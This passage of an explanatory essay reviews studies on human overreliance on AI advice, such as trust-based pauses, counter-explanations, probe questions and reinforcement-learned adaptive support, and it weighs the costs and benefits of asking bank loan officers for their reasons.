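In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer 30 questions each. For each question, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Some participants were doctors making diagnoses. Doctors who initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

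In one experiment on science questions, the system made people wait ten seconds before their final choice, but only when their trust was above 8. The pauses reduced overreliance. No group had to pause every time, so the experiment doesn't show that selective pauses work better than constant ones.

The researchers did make that comparison for counter-explanations, which are short notes on why the AI might be wrong. Showing these only to people with high trust generally worked better than always showing them. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if the notes always appeared than if they never appeared. The comparison is imperfect because earlier notes could affect who had high trust later.

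The bigger, practical problem is that the system measured trust by asking people to rate it after every question, which adds friction too. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from the earlier answers instead. None scored above 0.5 at detecting high trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Another approach is to identify who relies too much on AI. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, gave people timed logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. Two of the puzzles were probes in which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Answers to well-chosen probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether someone would be in the more overreliant half of participants. Adapting the help then made that half more accurate and made little difference to the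 others.

A bank could similarly slip a few old files with known bad recommendations into an officer's queue, and ask for her reasons only if she accepted those recommendations. It would have to repeat the test, since Swaroop and colleagues expect overreliance to vary with the task and perhaps the day. It should probably also tell staff about these files, which might make them more careful.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) let software choose, for each question, whether to show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, help only on request, or offer no help. They trained the software on data from 142 people who had chosen exercises for fictional characters, then tested it in experiments with 316 and 964 people. In both experiments, the version trained for accuracy led to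 better decisions than any fixed form of help. The version trained for learning only sometimes improved learning significantly.

However, the software had information on whether the AI's advice on each question was right. The researchers used this as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A bank with that information would not need friction, because it could withhold the bad recommendations. The result shows what adaptive help might achieve with an excellent estimate of f for each file, and real estimates will be worse.

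### Costs and benefits outside the rule

The rule treats each request as separate, but requests affect one another. The alert fatigue seen in hospitals suggests that d falls as requests become more frequent. If so, a pointless request on a small, routine loan takes up 22 seconds and also makes the officer less likely to think when a request matters. The rule also leaves out annoyance, which may drive away users who are free to leave.

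Reasons can also expose faults in the system, as some doctors' comments on the kidney disease alert did. Suppose 100 reasons take 37 minutes in total, and one of them reveals that the AI ignores temporary closures. Fixing that fault could prevent more bad refusals than the other 99 reasons put together. But someone has to read the reasons, and c should include that time too. Each fault the bank fixes also lowers f, which weakens the case for continuing to ask about every file.
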